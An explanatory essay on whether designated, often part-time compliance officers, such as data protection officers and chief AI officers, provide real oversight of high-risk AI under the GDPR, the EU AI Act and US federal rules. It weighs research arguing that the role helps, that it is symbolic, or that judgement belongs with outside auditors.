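# Do Part-Time Compliance Officers Provide Real Oversight of High-Risk AI?

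## What these roles are and where AI rules call for them

Lawmakers who want an organisation to control a risk often make it name a person to oversee the matter. Organisations that handle a lot of personal data have data protection officers, banks have heads of information security, and universities that run experiments on people have ethics boards. A designated officer is a person whom an organisation must name, or chooses to name, to oversee compliance with a set of rules. The post often takes up only part of the holder's week, and many holders have another main post in the same organisation, which makes them dual-hatted. Governments and companies now use designated officers for high-risk AI, meaning AI used where errors can seriously harm people's safety or rights, as in hiring, credit, policing or medical care.

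Suppose a city buys software that scores applications for housing assistance and recommends approval, refusal or a closer look. The software comes with an AI risk assessment, a document that states what the system is for, who it could harm, what tests the supplier ran, what safeguards are in place and what risks remain. City policy requires a signature on this document. The head of the benefits office sends it to the city's privacy manager and asks for it back by Friday. The privacy manager already answers records requests, deals with data breaches and trains new staff.

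The privacy manager could respond in several ways. A designated officer may advise (for example, that the software should not use the applicant's postcode), monitor (by asking to see the quarterly error checks the office promised), or report to senior management or a regulator. Some officers can also approve or refuse, though fewer than the title suggests.

This work differs from that of the caseworkers who will use the software. A caseworker sees one application and one recommendation, and can accept or override it. This is the person most people mean by "a human in the loop". Suppose the software wrongly recommends refusal for 3 in 100 eligible applicants overall, but for 9 in 100 of those who file translated documents. A caseworker who handles fifteen files a day, few of them translated, could go weeks without seeing such an error and would have no way to tell a pattern from bad luck.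 An officer with a table of error rates by group could spot the problem quickly, provided that somebody made the table and the officer knew to ask for it. But the officer will never see the individual files that the software gets wrong. An organisation can therefore have excellent caseworkers and no working oversight of the system as a whole, or the reverse. AI rules often use "human oversight" for both kinds of work.

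### Older models of the role

European privacy law has the most detailed rules for such a post. Articles 37 to 39 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), provide for a data protection officer (DPO). Every public authority must appoint one, except courts acting in their judicial role. So must any organisation whose core activities involve large-scale, regular and systematic monitoring of people, or large-scale handling of sensitive data such as health records. The DPO may be an employee or an outside contractor, and several public bodies may share one. As a public authority, the city in the example already has a DPO, quite possibly the privacy manager.

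Article 38(6) expressly lets the DPO have other tasks and duties, provided the employer ensures they create no conflict of interests. The three articles set no minimum number of hours, but the employer must supply the resources the work requires. The employer must also involve the DPO "properly and in a timely manner" in every issue that touches personal data. It may not instruct the DPO on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the DPO for doing it. The DPO reports directly to the highest level of management.

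Those protections are easy to get around when the same person holds a second job. A manager who cannot punish someone for being an inconvenient DPO can still give them a poor review for their work as a records manager. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices data protection inside the EU's own institutions, accepts in its *Position paper* on the role that DPOs may have other functions. But it wants the institutions to evaluate their DPO work separately from their other duties and to appoint them for the longest term possible.

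The GDPR does not list approval among the DPO's tasks. Under Article 39, the DPO informs and advises, monitors compliance, cooperates with the regulator and, on request, advises on a data protection impact assessment, the GDPR's own form of risk assessment. The legal commentary in Thomas Helbing's *Tasks of the Data Protection Officer* describes this last task as providing advice and monitoring, "not leading it". The benefits office's request for a sign-off is therefore ambiguous. If the signature records that the privacy manager has read the document and attached comments, it is consistent with the GDPR. If it means that the privacy manager has accepted the remaining risk on the city's behalf, a DPO who signs will later have to monitor his or her own decision, which is the sort of conflict Article 38(6) is meant to prevent.

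Security rules give the named person more operational duties. New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial firms, 23 NYCRR Part 500, requires banks, insurers and other licensed firms above a certain size to designate a chief information security officer (CISO). The CISO oversees and implements the firm's security programme, enforces its security policy, and reports in writing to the board or its equivalent at least once a year. The CISO may work for the firm, an affiliate or an outside supplier. US health privacy rules likewise require every hospital to name a privacy official and a security official. These officers both build and assess the defences, so they have more practical influence than a DPO but are less independent of what they assess.

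The third model is a committee. Under US federal rules, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most federally funded research on human subjects before it starts. An IRB has at least five members, including at least one who is not a scientist and at least one with no other tie to the institution. Most members have other main jobs, typically as researchers or clinicians. Members may not review projects in which they have a conflicting interest. The board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and the institution's leadership cannot overrule a refusal. IRB members give the work only a small part of their time, but their board has a veto that even a full-time DPO lacks. The debate about part-time officers tends to confuse working hours with formal power.

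### What the EU AI Act asks of deployers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them. The city is a deployer. The Act does not create an AI officer equivalent to the DPO.

Article 26 of the Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the *Article 26* page of the European Commission's online guide. Deployers are free to organise their own resources in carrying out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. The duty concerns the people who watch the system in operation, so it is much closer to the caseworker's role than to the privacy manager's. It does not require anyone to hold a title, report to the board or have protection from dismissal.

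Article 26 also contains a good deal of work with no named owner. The deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system runs;
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months;
- tell workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace;
- inform people when such a system helps to make decisions about them;
- suspend use and alert the provider and the regulator when there is reason to think that the system presents a risk.

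A public authority must also check that the system appears in the EU's database, and may not use it if it doesn't. In a mid-sized city, these duties will probably fall to whoever already handles privacy or IT. Organisations seem inclined to treat the assignment as a formality. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, describes teams that answer the human oversight requirement by pointing to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough.

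Article 27 comes nearer to the document on the privacy manager's desk. It requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty falls on public bodies, on private firms that provide public services, and on users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of such public services, so a private hospital can fall under the duty as well as a city. As the European Commission's *Article 27* page sets it out, the assessment must describe:

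- the process in which the deployer will use the system, and how long and how often;
- the groups of people it is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them;
- the human oversight measures;
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaint channels.

The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act. Article 27 does not specify who inside the organisation writes, reviews or may reject the assessment, so a benefits office could write and sign its own.

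These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few weeks earlier Parliament and the Council amended the Act with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Commission wanted the duties to start once it found that standards and compliance tools were ready, but Parliament and the Council both insisted on fixed dates. The start date now depends on the kind of system and when it first reached the market.

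| High-risk system | Start of the deployer's duties |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone system for a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education or public benefits | 2 December 2027 (Articles 26 and 27) |
| AI in a product under EU safety law (Annex I), such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 (Article 26 only) |
| Older system, unchanged design, intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Older system, unchanged design, any other deployer | None, unless the design changes significantly |

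An "older" system is one whose type and model reached the market before the date that would otherwise apply. If the city buys housing software that is already on sale in 2026, and the supplier never significantly changes the design, the city has until August 2030 to comply. A private company with an equally old system might never have to. The GDPR already applies to the same software, including its duty to involve the DPO. For the next few years, European oversight of many high-risk systems will therefore rest on privacy law and on whatever each organisation chooses to do.

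The amending regulation did not change the wording of Article 26, but it reduced the work Article 27 requires. A deployer that has already done a data protection impact assessment may now refer to it or paste in the relevant parts. The original article already required the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing the Act, to develop a questionnaire template to simplify compliance. The amendment adds that the template must, where relevant, leave room for these references and excerpts. This will save effort, but it will probably also shift more of the Article 27 assessment to privacy staff, who hold the earlier one, and make it easier to complete by copying.

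A third change concerns competence. The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They must now take measures to support its development, but they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. Article 26 still requires competent people to oversee high-risk systems in use. Article 4's general provision is the Act's only competence requirement for the privacy manager who reads the risk assessment.

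### US federal agencies and other jurisdictions

The United States government did create an officer, for its own agencies. The rule is a memorandum from the White House budget office, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually cited as M-25-21. It gave every agency head 60 days to retain or designate a chief AI officer (CAIO). Dual-hatting is open policy: the agency may pick an existing official, such as its chief information officer or chief data officer, provided that the person has significant expertise in AI. By October 2026 several had done so, among them the Commerce and Labor departments, according to GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order told agencies to use for AI,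 and some of these officials now have it in their titles.)

The memorandum assigns CAIOs two duties that are in tension, promoting the use of AI in their agencies and overseeing compliance with the rules for "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. A CAIO can declare a use high-impact even if the office that runs it disagrees, exempt small pilots from the minimum safeguards by certifying them, and waive individual safeguards after a written risk determination. The CAIO may not delegate the waiver decision and must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum safeguards.

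M-25-21 is clearer than European law about what a signature means. Before an agency deploys a high-impact system, someone in the agency who had no part in developing it must review the impact assessment and identify concerns or gaps. Those comments go into the file and to the official who accepts the risk and signs for it. Reviewing and accepting are separate acts, normally done by separate people. M-25-21 separately requires training for the staff who operate the system and human oversight of its use. If the housing office were a federal agency, the privacy manager could be the reviewer, and somebody else would have to sign the decision.

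The review is weaker than it used to be, though. Langevin (2026) notes in *Who Governs Government AI?* that the Biden administration's earlier memorandum gave the independent evaluation to the CAIO or an agency advisory board, whereas now anyone in the agency who is uninvolved can do it. Langevin also finds that some CAIOs are career officials with technical expertise and dedicated staff, while others are acting or hold another post as well, with unrelated duties and little support. There is no common minimum for resources.

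Outside the EU and the US federal government, AI laws have tended to require a process but leave the staffing open. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 and before the legislature began amending it, required deployers to run a risk management programme that specified the personnel involved, but not to appoint an officer. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses that offer high-impact AI to provide for human management and supervision of it, and leaves the details to secondary rules. Large foreign firms must also appoint a domestic representative there, but that representative is a contact point for the authorities and has little to do with judging AI systems. These laws change quickly, and two examples cannot rule out that another state or Asian country requires a named AI officer.

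### Four tests of real oversight

A name on a form satisfies some of these rules and tells an outsider very little. Whether the privacy manager provides real oversight depends on four things:

1. **Timing.** The officer learns of the system while the organisation can still change or drop it.
2. **Understanding.** The officer can follow the risk assessment well enough to notice what is wrong or missing.
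3. **Freedom to object.** The officer can object without paying for it in pay, promotion or standing, in either job.
4. **Effect.** The officer's objections change what the organisation deploys.

In the housing example, the Friday deadline suggests a timing problem, and a signed purchase contract would confirm it. Understanding requires more than literacy in the subject. The privacy manager may follow every sentence of the assessment and still not ask whether the supplier tested the software on applicants like the city's.

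Existing law covers the tests unevenly. The GDPR's rules for DPOs cover timing, expertise and freedom to object, but not effect, since the organisation may hear the DPO out and go ahead anyway. The IRB rules are strongest on effect. M-25-21 puts the reviewer's comments in front of the person who accepts the risk, which helps with timing, but it requires only that the reviewer work in the agency and have had no part in the development. The AI Act requires competence and authority of the people who oversee a system once it is running, long after the decision to buy it.

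Effect is the hardest of the four to observe. It can't be measured by counting refusals, because an officer who never refuses anything may be rubber-stamping, that is, approving without an examination that could have led to refusal. Or colleagues may know what the officer will object to and fix it before they send the file, in which case the officer has had a large effect that the record does not show. An overruled objection is not always a failure either, because officers are sometimes wrong. The useful comparison is between the systems the organisation runs and those it would have run without an officer. Outsiders can rarely make that comparison directly, so they look for signs of the officer's effect, such as a narrower use, a raised threshold, an extra check or a cancelled purchase.

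None of the tests depends on working hours. An officer with one day a week for the role would pass all four if they heard of a purchase early, understood the assessment and could hold up the contract, while a full-time officer who got the file after signature would fail the first. Hours still matter because passing the tests takes time. Hearing about a system early means sitting in on procurement meetings, and understanding it may take days of reading and questions to the supplier. The privacy manager has to fit this work around records requests and staff training.

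## Three views of what a part-time officer achieves

People who study designated officers disagree about what someone in the privacy manager's position can achieve. Some think naming a person helps, even for a few hours a week, because work that nobody is responsible for does not get done. Others think the post mostly makes an organisation look compliant. A third group would take the judgement away from employees altogether, whatever their hours. Most of these arguments come from research on equal opportunity and privacy, where organisations had in-house officers long before housing offices bought scoring software.

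### A named person helps, even part-time

The case for the role starts with the sociologist Max Weber's advice that executives who want to achieve a specialised goal should appoint specialists and give them the authority to pursue it. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) uses this advice to explain why some corporate equal opportunity programmes work better than others. Employees tend to ignore newly announced goals and keep to their old routines, either because they have too much else to take in or because they have come to value the old ones. University departments now advertise jobs openly, for example, but their heads still ask friends for leads. When everyone shares responsibility for a goal but it is nobody's main job, a manager with production quotas and financial targets may well neglect it.

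Many of the deployer's duties under the AI Act can be neglected in this way. Benefits office staff have a backlog of applications to clear, and they have little reason to ask whether the software's logs are kept for six months or whether anyone has compared error rates for translated and untranslated files. If the city assigns these jobs to the privacy manager, at least one person has a reason to ask about them.

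A part-time officer's work may consist mostly of asking questions. For *Why Firms Need Diversity Managers and Task Forces*, Dobbin and Kalev interviewed line managers, personnel managers and diversity staff at 89 American firms. They describe "evaluation apprehension", in which managers take more care over a decision when they know somebody may ask about it. The diversity chief of an electronics firm near Boston told them the job was to keep asking managers, after they had filled a post, "why this person, why not that person?" A line manager at a Californian food company said having to explain such choices to superiors "keeps you honest".

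This mechanism suits a part-time officer because asking a question takes far less time than doing the work it prompts. If the privacy manager asks every quarter for error rates by language of application, the benefits office has to do the counting. If managers cannot predict which of their systems will attract questions, a few questions can affect many decisions. But the officer needs enough standing for managers to care about the questions, and enough knowledge to recognise a bad answer.

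Weber's advice gives less support to dual-hatting. As Kalev and colleagues describe it, organisations that follow him appoint full-time staff instead of leaving a task to line managers or people with other responsibilities. A privacy manager who must answer records requests by a legal deadline is under similar pressure to a line manager with a quota. But Kalev and colleagues also count diversity committees, whose members come from different departments, as a way of assigning responsibility, and they found more women and minorities in management after firms set them up. The argument depends more on having a clear owner than a full-time one, provided that the owner's other work leaves some time for this work.

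Its defenders can add that an insider knows things an outside reviewer would not learn from documents. After years of handling records requests, the privacy manager may know that the benefits office scans translated papers so badly that software will misread them. The officer's other job can also help, because someone who attends the city's IT planning meetings for that job may hear of a purchase months before the contract.

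The best-known research on what insiders can do is by Bamberger and Mulligan, two legal scholars at Berkeley. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, they interviewed chief privacy officers whom peers had identified as industry leaders in the United States. In *Privacy in Europe* (2013), they extended the project to France, Germany and Spain, using interviews and questionnaires, and called the lessons tentative. American privacy statutes were patchy throughout this period, yet companies were putting large resources into privacy staff, training and new procedures. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute this investment to several forces, including an active consumer protection regulator (the Federal Trade Commission, or FTC), laws that made firms disclose data breaches, and the growth of a privacy profession.

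After more than 100 interviews in five countries, the researchers had a clear idea of the officer who makes a difference. They described this person to the law professor Daniel Solove as "boundary-spanning", with one foot inside the company and one outside. Such an officer has high status and access to the board, talks to regulators, campaigners and counterparts at other firms, and translates what they expect into company policy. In the leading firms, the officer is supported by staff with privacy expertise who sit inside the business units and raise problems while engineers are still designing a product.

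Yahoo is their main example. In 2004 the company gave the Chinese government information that identified the dissident journalist Shi Tao, who went to prison. Some years later it fought the US National Security Agency's demands for customer data in a secret court. Bamberger and Mulligan say the law had not changed in between, but Yahoo had given its privacy staff more power and money and had set up a programme on business and human rights. The example is only suggestive, because Yahoo had also been through a congressional hearing, lawsuits and worldwide condemnation over the Shi Tao case, any of which could have changed its behaviour without a stronger privacy office.

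The interviews also only partly support the case for a part-time role. Bamberger and Mulligan sought out leaders, so their interviews don't show how an average officer fares. They told Solove that these leaders were preceded by low-level managers without status or influence and mid-level managers who stepped in without expertise, in companies whose policies were missing or ignored. A city privacy manager who gets a risk assessment on a Wednesday and must return it by Friday has more in common with those earlier managers. The interviews support having a named person with rank, allies and outside contacts, none of which requires a full working week.

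Small organisations often have too little compliance work for a full-time officer, so the realistic alternative to a part-time officer is usually no officer. If a town runs three high-risk systems, a generous estimate is that each needs ten days of review in the year of purchase and then one day of monitoring a month. Even if the town bought all three in the same year and monitored them for all twelve months, the work would take 66 days, or about three-tenths of a working year. In later years it would take 36 days. A full-time officer would spend most of the year on other work, and so would in practice oversee the systems part-time.

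European privacy regulators have long taken this side. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), called the DPO a cornerstone of accountability in its guidelines on the role. Under the GDPR, accountability means that an organisation must comply and be able to demonstrate that it does. A regulator who oversees many thousands of organisations benefits from having one person in each who knows what data it holds and can answer the regulator's questions. In the press release for the EDPB's *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), EDPB chair Anu Talus said that DPOs "play an important part in contributing to compliance". When the EDPB's members found DPOs without enough resources or independence, they recommended strengthening the role. People who regard the role as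 a symbol would see the same problems as a sign that organisations had wanted a weak officer.

### The role is mostly symbolic

The sceptical argument is almost as old as the research on compliance. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt formal structures, meaning official departments, posts and programmes, not only to coordinate complicated work, as was usually assumed, but also because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as proper. This helped to explain why so many organisations have offices and procedures that seem to have little to do with their work. A hospital or school with the expected offices looks legitimate, and legitimacy brings money and protection whether or not the offices do any good.

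These structures then get in the way of daily work. A general rule will fit some cases badly, and two rules may conflict. An organisation that enforced all its rules could not get its work done, and one that openly dropped them would lose its legitimacy. Meyer and Rowan called the usual response decoupling, in which the organisation keeps the structure but works much as before. Some signs they listed are vague goals, ceremonial inspections and managers who stop collecting figures that could show failure. Hospitals, they wrote, "treat, not cure, patients", and so they count treatments rather than cures.

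This does not require bad faith. Colleagues in a decoupled organisation assume that everyone is competent and doing their job. That assumption lets daily work go on, and serious inspection would violate it. If the privacy manager asked the head of the benefits office for the supplier's raw test data, the request would imply that the head had bought the software carelessly. It is easier, and more polite, to read the summary and sign. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where outsiders find it hard to judge results, as in schools and government agencies, and less where customers can inspect the product, as with cars. Their reasoning suggests that decoupling is likely in AI oversight, because an officer's effect is hard to observe.

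Kalev and colleagues cite and accept this account of decoupling, but they see a designated officer as the remedy, since programmes drift away from practice most easily when nobody monitors them. Meyer and Rowan's reasoning applies to the officer too, because the post is itself part of the formal structure. An organisation can decouple it by appointing someone and leaving that person out of the meetings where managers make decisions.

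The sociologist Lauren Edelman added an explanation of why outsiders let this happen. Almost all companies have anti-discrimination policies, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented at senior levels. One reason, according to Edelman in *Working Law*, is that the statutes are broad and ambiguous, which leaves managers to work out what they mean. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020), in which a law professor applies the theory to privacy, describes the process in stages. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without defining it. Personnel managers and company lawyers filled the gap, and since they worked for the employer, they read the law as an instruction to reduce the risk of lawsuits. They wrote policies, set up complaint procedures, created diversity offices and kept detailed records, picking up ideas through their professional networks. Employees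 with a grievance then went to these internal bodies first, so company staff were deciding from day to day what the law required.

In the last stage, the courts adopt the companies' version. Judges first mention that an employer has a complaint procedure, later treat it as relevant evidence, and finally accept its existence as enough. The Supreme Court contributed to this in two harassment cases. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986) it suggested that a good grievance procedure might protect an employer from liability, and in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998) it turned that suggestion into a formal defence. Edelman called this process "legal endogeneity" because the organisations that the law regulates shape its content.

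Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the claim about judges in *When organizations rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges increasingly inferred that an employer had not discriminated from the mere presence of its policies and procedures. They did so most often when the employee had little power, or when the case depended on something they could not observe, such as the employer's intent. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on such structures without examining them. The pattern was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. The three scholars suspect that busy judges take a mental shortcut, associating orderly procedures with a fair and rational employer. Judges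 who have already decided for the employer may also cite its policies to support the ruling, which could explain part of the link.

If judges or regulators treat AI officers this way, an organisation gains as much from an officer who does nothing as from one who works, and the idle one costs less. The AI Act leaves room for this treatment because it requires human overseers to have competence and authority, which are the kind of open terms that compliance staff define for themselves. A regulator can check that a person has the title, but cannot easily see whether colleagues listen to them. American judges were most willing to accept appearances in a similar situation. It is unknown whether Europe's AI regulators will do the same, because they have not yet begun to enforce these duties and, unlike judges, can investigate on their own initiative.

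Waldman found the early stages of the process in privacy. He interviewed engineers, privacy staff and executives of compliance software firms, and attended the industry's conferences. In-house lawyers and privacy staff at three large American technology companies told him they relied heavily on checklists. Software vendors sell ready-made templates for the same purpose. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". A former Google engineer thought the privacy team, like everyone else, had not wanted to get in the way of creative work. In earlier interviews with engineers, Waldman had found that many made privacy decisions ad hoc and put speed and efficiency first, whatever the chief privacy officer believed.

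Waldman's account is very different from Bamberger and Mulligan's. They interviewed engineers and others, but their work centres on privacy officers at admired firms, while Waldman's most telling quotations come from people whose work went through privacy reviews. Both accounts could describe the same company, one with a respected officer at the top and a box-ticking routine further down. Bamberger and Mulligan propose putting expert staff inside each business unit to try to close that gap, but the city's privacy manager has no such staff.

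Waldman writes that many privacy officers work hard to protect consumers but are "pushing against a powerful tide". He and Edelman also accept that policies and offices can have real effects when a company takes them seriously. This weakens the sceptical case, because it is hard to say in advance which offices will turn out to be symbolic. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a commentary on Edelman's book, proposes future research on the conditions under which symbolic structures might be effective. Until those conditions are known, a sceptic can explain any outcome by calling officers who fail symbols and those who succeed exceptions.

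### How a weak officer could do harm

A symbolic officer might seem harmless, merely a waste of a salary. Sceptics have two reasons to think otherwise.

The officer may create false assurance. In *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, a review of Edelman's book, Dobbin warns that symbolic measures can make people complacent without addressing the problem. He draws on her survey of psychological research, in which employees who had seen an equal-opportunity notice or a diversity seminar became worse at noticing discrimination around them. Something similar could happen in the housing office. Once the privacy manager has signed the risk assessment, caseworkers have less reason to doubt a recommendation and the council has less reason to ask for an independent test, even though the check took place only on paper. If so, a city with a weak officer could end up with less scrutiny than a city with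 none, where nobody assumes that the system has been checked.

The officer may also take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for people who are held responsible when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Her examples were operators such as pilots, but a designated officer who signs the assessment and has no veto also fits the description. If a newspaper reports that the software wrongly refused hundreds of eligible families, the mayor can point to the privacy manager's name on the assessment. The GDPR and the AI Act hold the city itself responsible for its duties, so the law would not accept this excuse, but voters and the privacy manager's next employer might accept it.

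Scapegoating the officer does wider harm. The head of the benefits office chose the software, set the deadline and could have paid for better tests. If somebody else will take the blame, the head has less reason to choose carefully, allow enough time or pay for more testing next time. Officers who see that they could be blamed will protect themselves, often by putting every possible reservation in writing. Their comments become long and defensive, and managers learn to skip them.

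Defenders of the role can reply that managers can also escape blame when no officer signs, since each can say the matter was someone else's responsibility. Both risks are smaller if the signed form records which documents the officer read, what they requested but did not receive, and who made the decision. Some risk remains, because a mayor facing criticism may cite the signature and leave out those details.

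### The judgement belongs outside the organisation

Another group of critics thinks that sceptics like Edelman have described the problem correctly and that no reform of the in-house post will solve it. Their argument concerns dependence and expertise.

The organisation that wants to use the software pays the officer's salary. Even an officer with no second job for managers to use against them must keep working with the people whose projects they obstruct. The officer may object freely to small things but hesitate when an objection would cancel a contract that the mayor has announced. The best-protected officer is therefore still likely to be weakest on the few decisions that matter most. The officer's honesty makes little difference, because people who depend on an institution come to see its problems from the inside and find its reasons sensible. In its extreme form this is capture, where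 overseers come to serve the interests of those they oversee.

The other problem is that few people have the expertise to critically examine how an AI system was tested, and most small organisations will never employ one. Suppose sixty cities buy the same housing software, and each gives its privacy manager five days to read the assessment. Together the managers spend 300 working days, more than a specialist works in a year, reading much the same document for the first time. A shared team could spend those days testing the software itself, and after a few such products it would know where they usually fail. Each city would still have some work to do, because applicants differ between cities and only the city knows how many of its applicants file translated documents.

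*Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, argued that policy on algorithmic accountability had neglected a lesson from other fields, the importance of letting third parties participate effectively. It surveyed audits in finance, environmental protection and health, and found that they differ greatly in design, including in the auditor's access and independence. It concluded that audits alone would probably not produce accountability, and that a good deal depends on how lawmakers set them up.

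Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark later proposed a more developed system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would license private regulators, set the results they must achieve, and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. These regulators could hire specialists no city could afford, and a government could withdraw the licence of one that was too lenient with its customers. But regulators would have an incentive to be lenient because their customers pay them, and governments might not notice quickly enough.

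Unlike insiders, outsiders come only from time to time, often after the organisation has made its choice, and they see what it shows them. Waldman describes an independent assessment of Google's privacy programme, required by the FTC, whose conclusions rested almost entirely on Google's own statements. Decades earlier, Meyer and Rowan had noticed that outsiders, too, tend to avoid inspecting organisations they need to trust. An outside auditor doesn't depend on the organisation for a salary, as the officer does, but may depend on it as a client or for access.

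Supporters of outside judgement can still keep the officer. Somebody in the city must keep the logs, answer the examiner's questions and raise the alarm between visits, and the privacy manager could do that well in a few hours a week. These supporters disagree with Kalev and colleagues about what to ask of the privacy manager. They think the manager should gather the facts, and somebody with no stake in the purchase should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

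These camps overlap more than their summaries suggest. Dobbin co-wrote much of the research in favour of appointing diversity managers, and in his review he calls Edelman's evidence that symbolic measures satisfy the courts "overwhelming". He ends by looking back to the 1970s, when the federal government set standards for its contractors and enforced them. Those contractors had both an internal officer and an external authority that could check the officer's results.

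### Five questions on which the views part

Of these scholars, only Raji's team and Hadfield and Clark were writing about AI, and none discussed a city official with a few spare hours a week. Their arguments still lead to different expectations of such an official.

| Question | A named person helps | The role is mostly symbolic | The judgement belongs outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does naming an officer change outcomes? | Yes, modestly, and more where the officer asks questions and follows up | It produces policies and documents, and changes little in what the organisation deploys | It catches cheap mistakes and misses those that are expensive to fix |
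| Does working time matter? | A few hours do some good, and more hours do more | More hours mostly produce more paperwork | Extra hours for an insider achieve less than the same hours in a shared expert team |
| Can the officer be independent enough? | Yes, with access to top management and protection from reprisals | Protections exist on paper, and officers learn which objections to drop | Not on the decisions that matter most to the employer |
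| Can the officer judge the risks? | Usually, with training, local knowledge and help on technical points | Skill matters little, because a checklist takes the place of judgement | Rarely, because the necessary specialists are too scarce to spread around |
| What does outside pressure add? | It strengthens an officer who would do some good without it | It changes conduct only if it targets results; a demand for documents brings documents | It is the main safeguard, and the officer's job is to support it |

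A rise in the number of risk assessments after an appointment is consistent with all three views, since even the sceptics expect more documents. Cancelled purchases and fewer wrongful decisions would be evidence against the sceptics. Researchers must also separate the officer's effect from the employer's attitude. A city that already worries about its software is more likely to appoint an officer, so comparing cities with and without officers will make the role look more effective than it is. Following the same organisations before and after an appointment is better, though a scandal that prompts the appointment can also prompt other improvements.

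The defenders' case depends on even a few hours a week doing some good. If officers with two hours a week do no better than no officer, and the benefits begin only at, say, two days, then the claim that even a part-time officer helps is true for some part-time jobs but false for the kind that many organisations offer. The sceptics' case is weaker if overworked officers mainly complain that they lack time to investigate, and officers with more time do investigate. That would mean that a shortage of hours had prevented investigations, and that the role was not merely for show.

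An officer's independence is tested when they object to something the organisation badly wants. A survey in which officers report that nobody instructs them does not settle whether they are independent, because an officer who never raises such an objection will rarely receive an instruction. It would be more informative to know what happened to the objections and to the officers' careers in the following years.

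Researchers could measure competence by giving working officers a risk assessment with a serious flaw, such as tests that left out applicants with translated documents, and seeing who finds it. If most officers miss the flaw, the case for shared expertise becomes much stronger. The sceptics would be interested instead in officers who find the flaw but would have signed the assessment anyway in their own jobs.

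Outside pressure is the hardest of the five to settle, because people on all sides want more of it. The EDPB, for example, values DPOs and also encourages regulators to enforce more. It would be useful to compare similar officers under strict and lax enforcement. If officers under a lax regulator still change what their organisations do, the role has some effect of its own, as Weber's advice implies. If their effect disappears without outside pressure, a law that requires an officer but funds no enforcement will achieve very little.

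## Whether naming an officer changes outcomes

A year after the city asks its privacy manager to check the housing software, it might have a full set of signed risk assessments where it used to have none. The benefits office might have changed how it works, for example by comparing error rates for translated and untranslated applications every quarter. And the software might be refusing fewer eligible families. Defenders of the role mostly care about this last change, but most of the research measures paperwork or procedures.

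One of these results can occur without the others. The city can file careful assessments of a system that nobody ever changes, and the benefits office can compare error rates for years without asking the supplier to fix anything. Researchers can find records of documents and meetings, but not of wrongful refusals that never happened. To measure an effect on harm, they need a count that somebody keeps whether or not there is an officer. Researchers studying corporate diversity have something close to this, because larger American employers must report the make-up of their workforce to the government every year.

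### Diversity committees and full-time staff

Kalev and colleagues used those reports to follow 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002, with a median of 25 years of data per workplace. They also interviewed a personnel manager at each one about when the employer had started and stopped seven diversity programmes. Three of the programmes make somebody responsible for progress. An employer can adopt an affirmative action plan, setting yearly goals and normally naming an official to pursue them, or it can set up a diversity committee or hire full-time diversity staff. The other four are diversity training, scoring managers on their diversity record, networking groups and mentoring.

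The researchers compared each workplace before and after it adopted a programme, which cancels out anything that stays the same, such as its industry or a long-standing commitment to fair hiring. They also adjusted for national trends and for changes in each workplace's size, lawsuits, recruitment policy and local supply of workers.

They report their results as changes in odds. If 20 of 100 managers are white women, the odds that a manager is a white woman are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A 10 per cent rise takes the odds to 0.275, or between 21 and 22 managers in 100. The table gives the change in odds and, in brackets, the estimated percentage of managers from each group before and after the average adopter introduced the programme.

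| What the employer set up | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% (13.2 to 14.2) | No reliable change (1.7 to 1.7) | +4% (2.4 to 2.5) |
| Diversity committee | +19% (23.0 to 26.2) | +27% (1.4 to 1.8) | +12% (2.0 to 2.2) |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% (15.7 to 17.1) | +13% (1.4 to 1.6) | +14% (2.1 to 2.4) |

In a workplace with 90 managers, roughly the average for the sample, a committee meant about three more white women in management, and about one more black woman for every three such workplaces. Full-time staff meant one more white woman, and one more black man for every four such workplaces. Kalev and colleagues call the effects modest and say that these programmes alone will not soon change the makeup of management.

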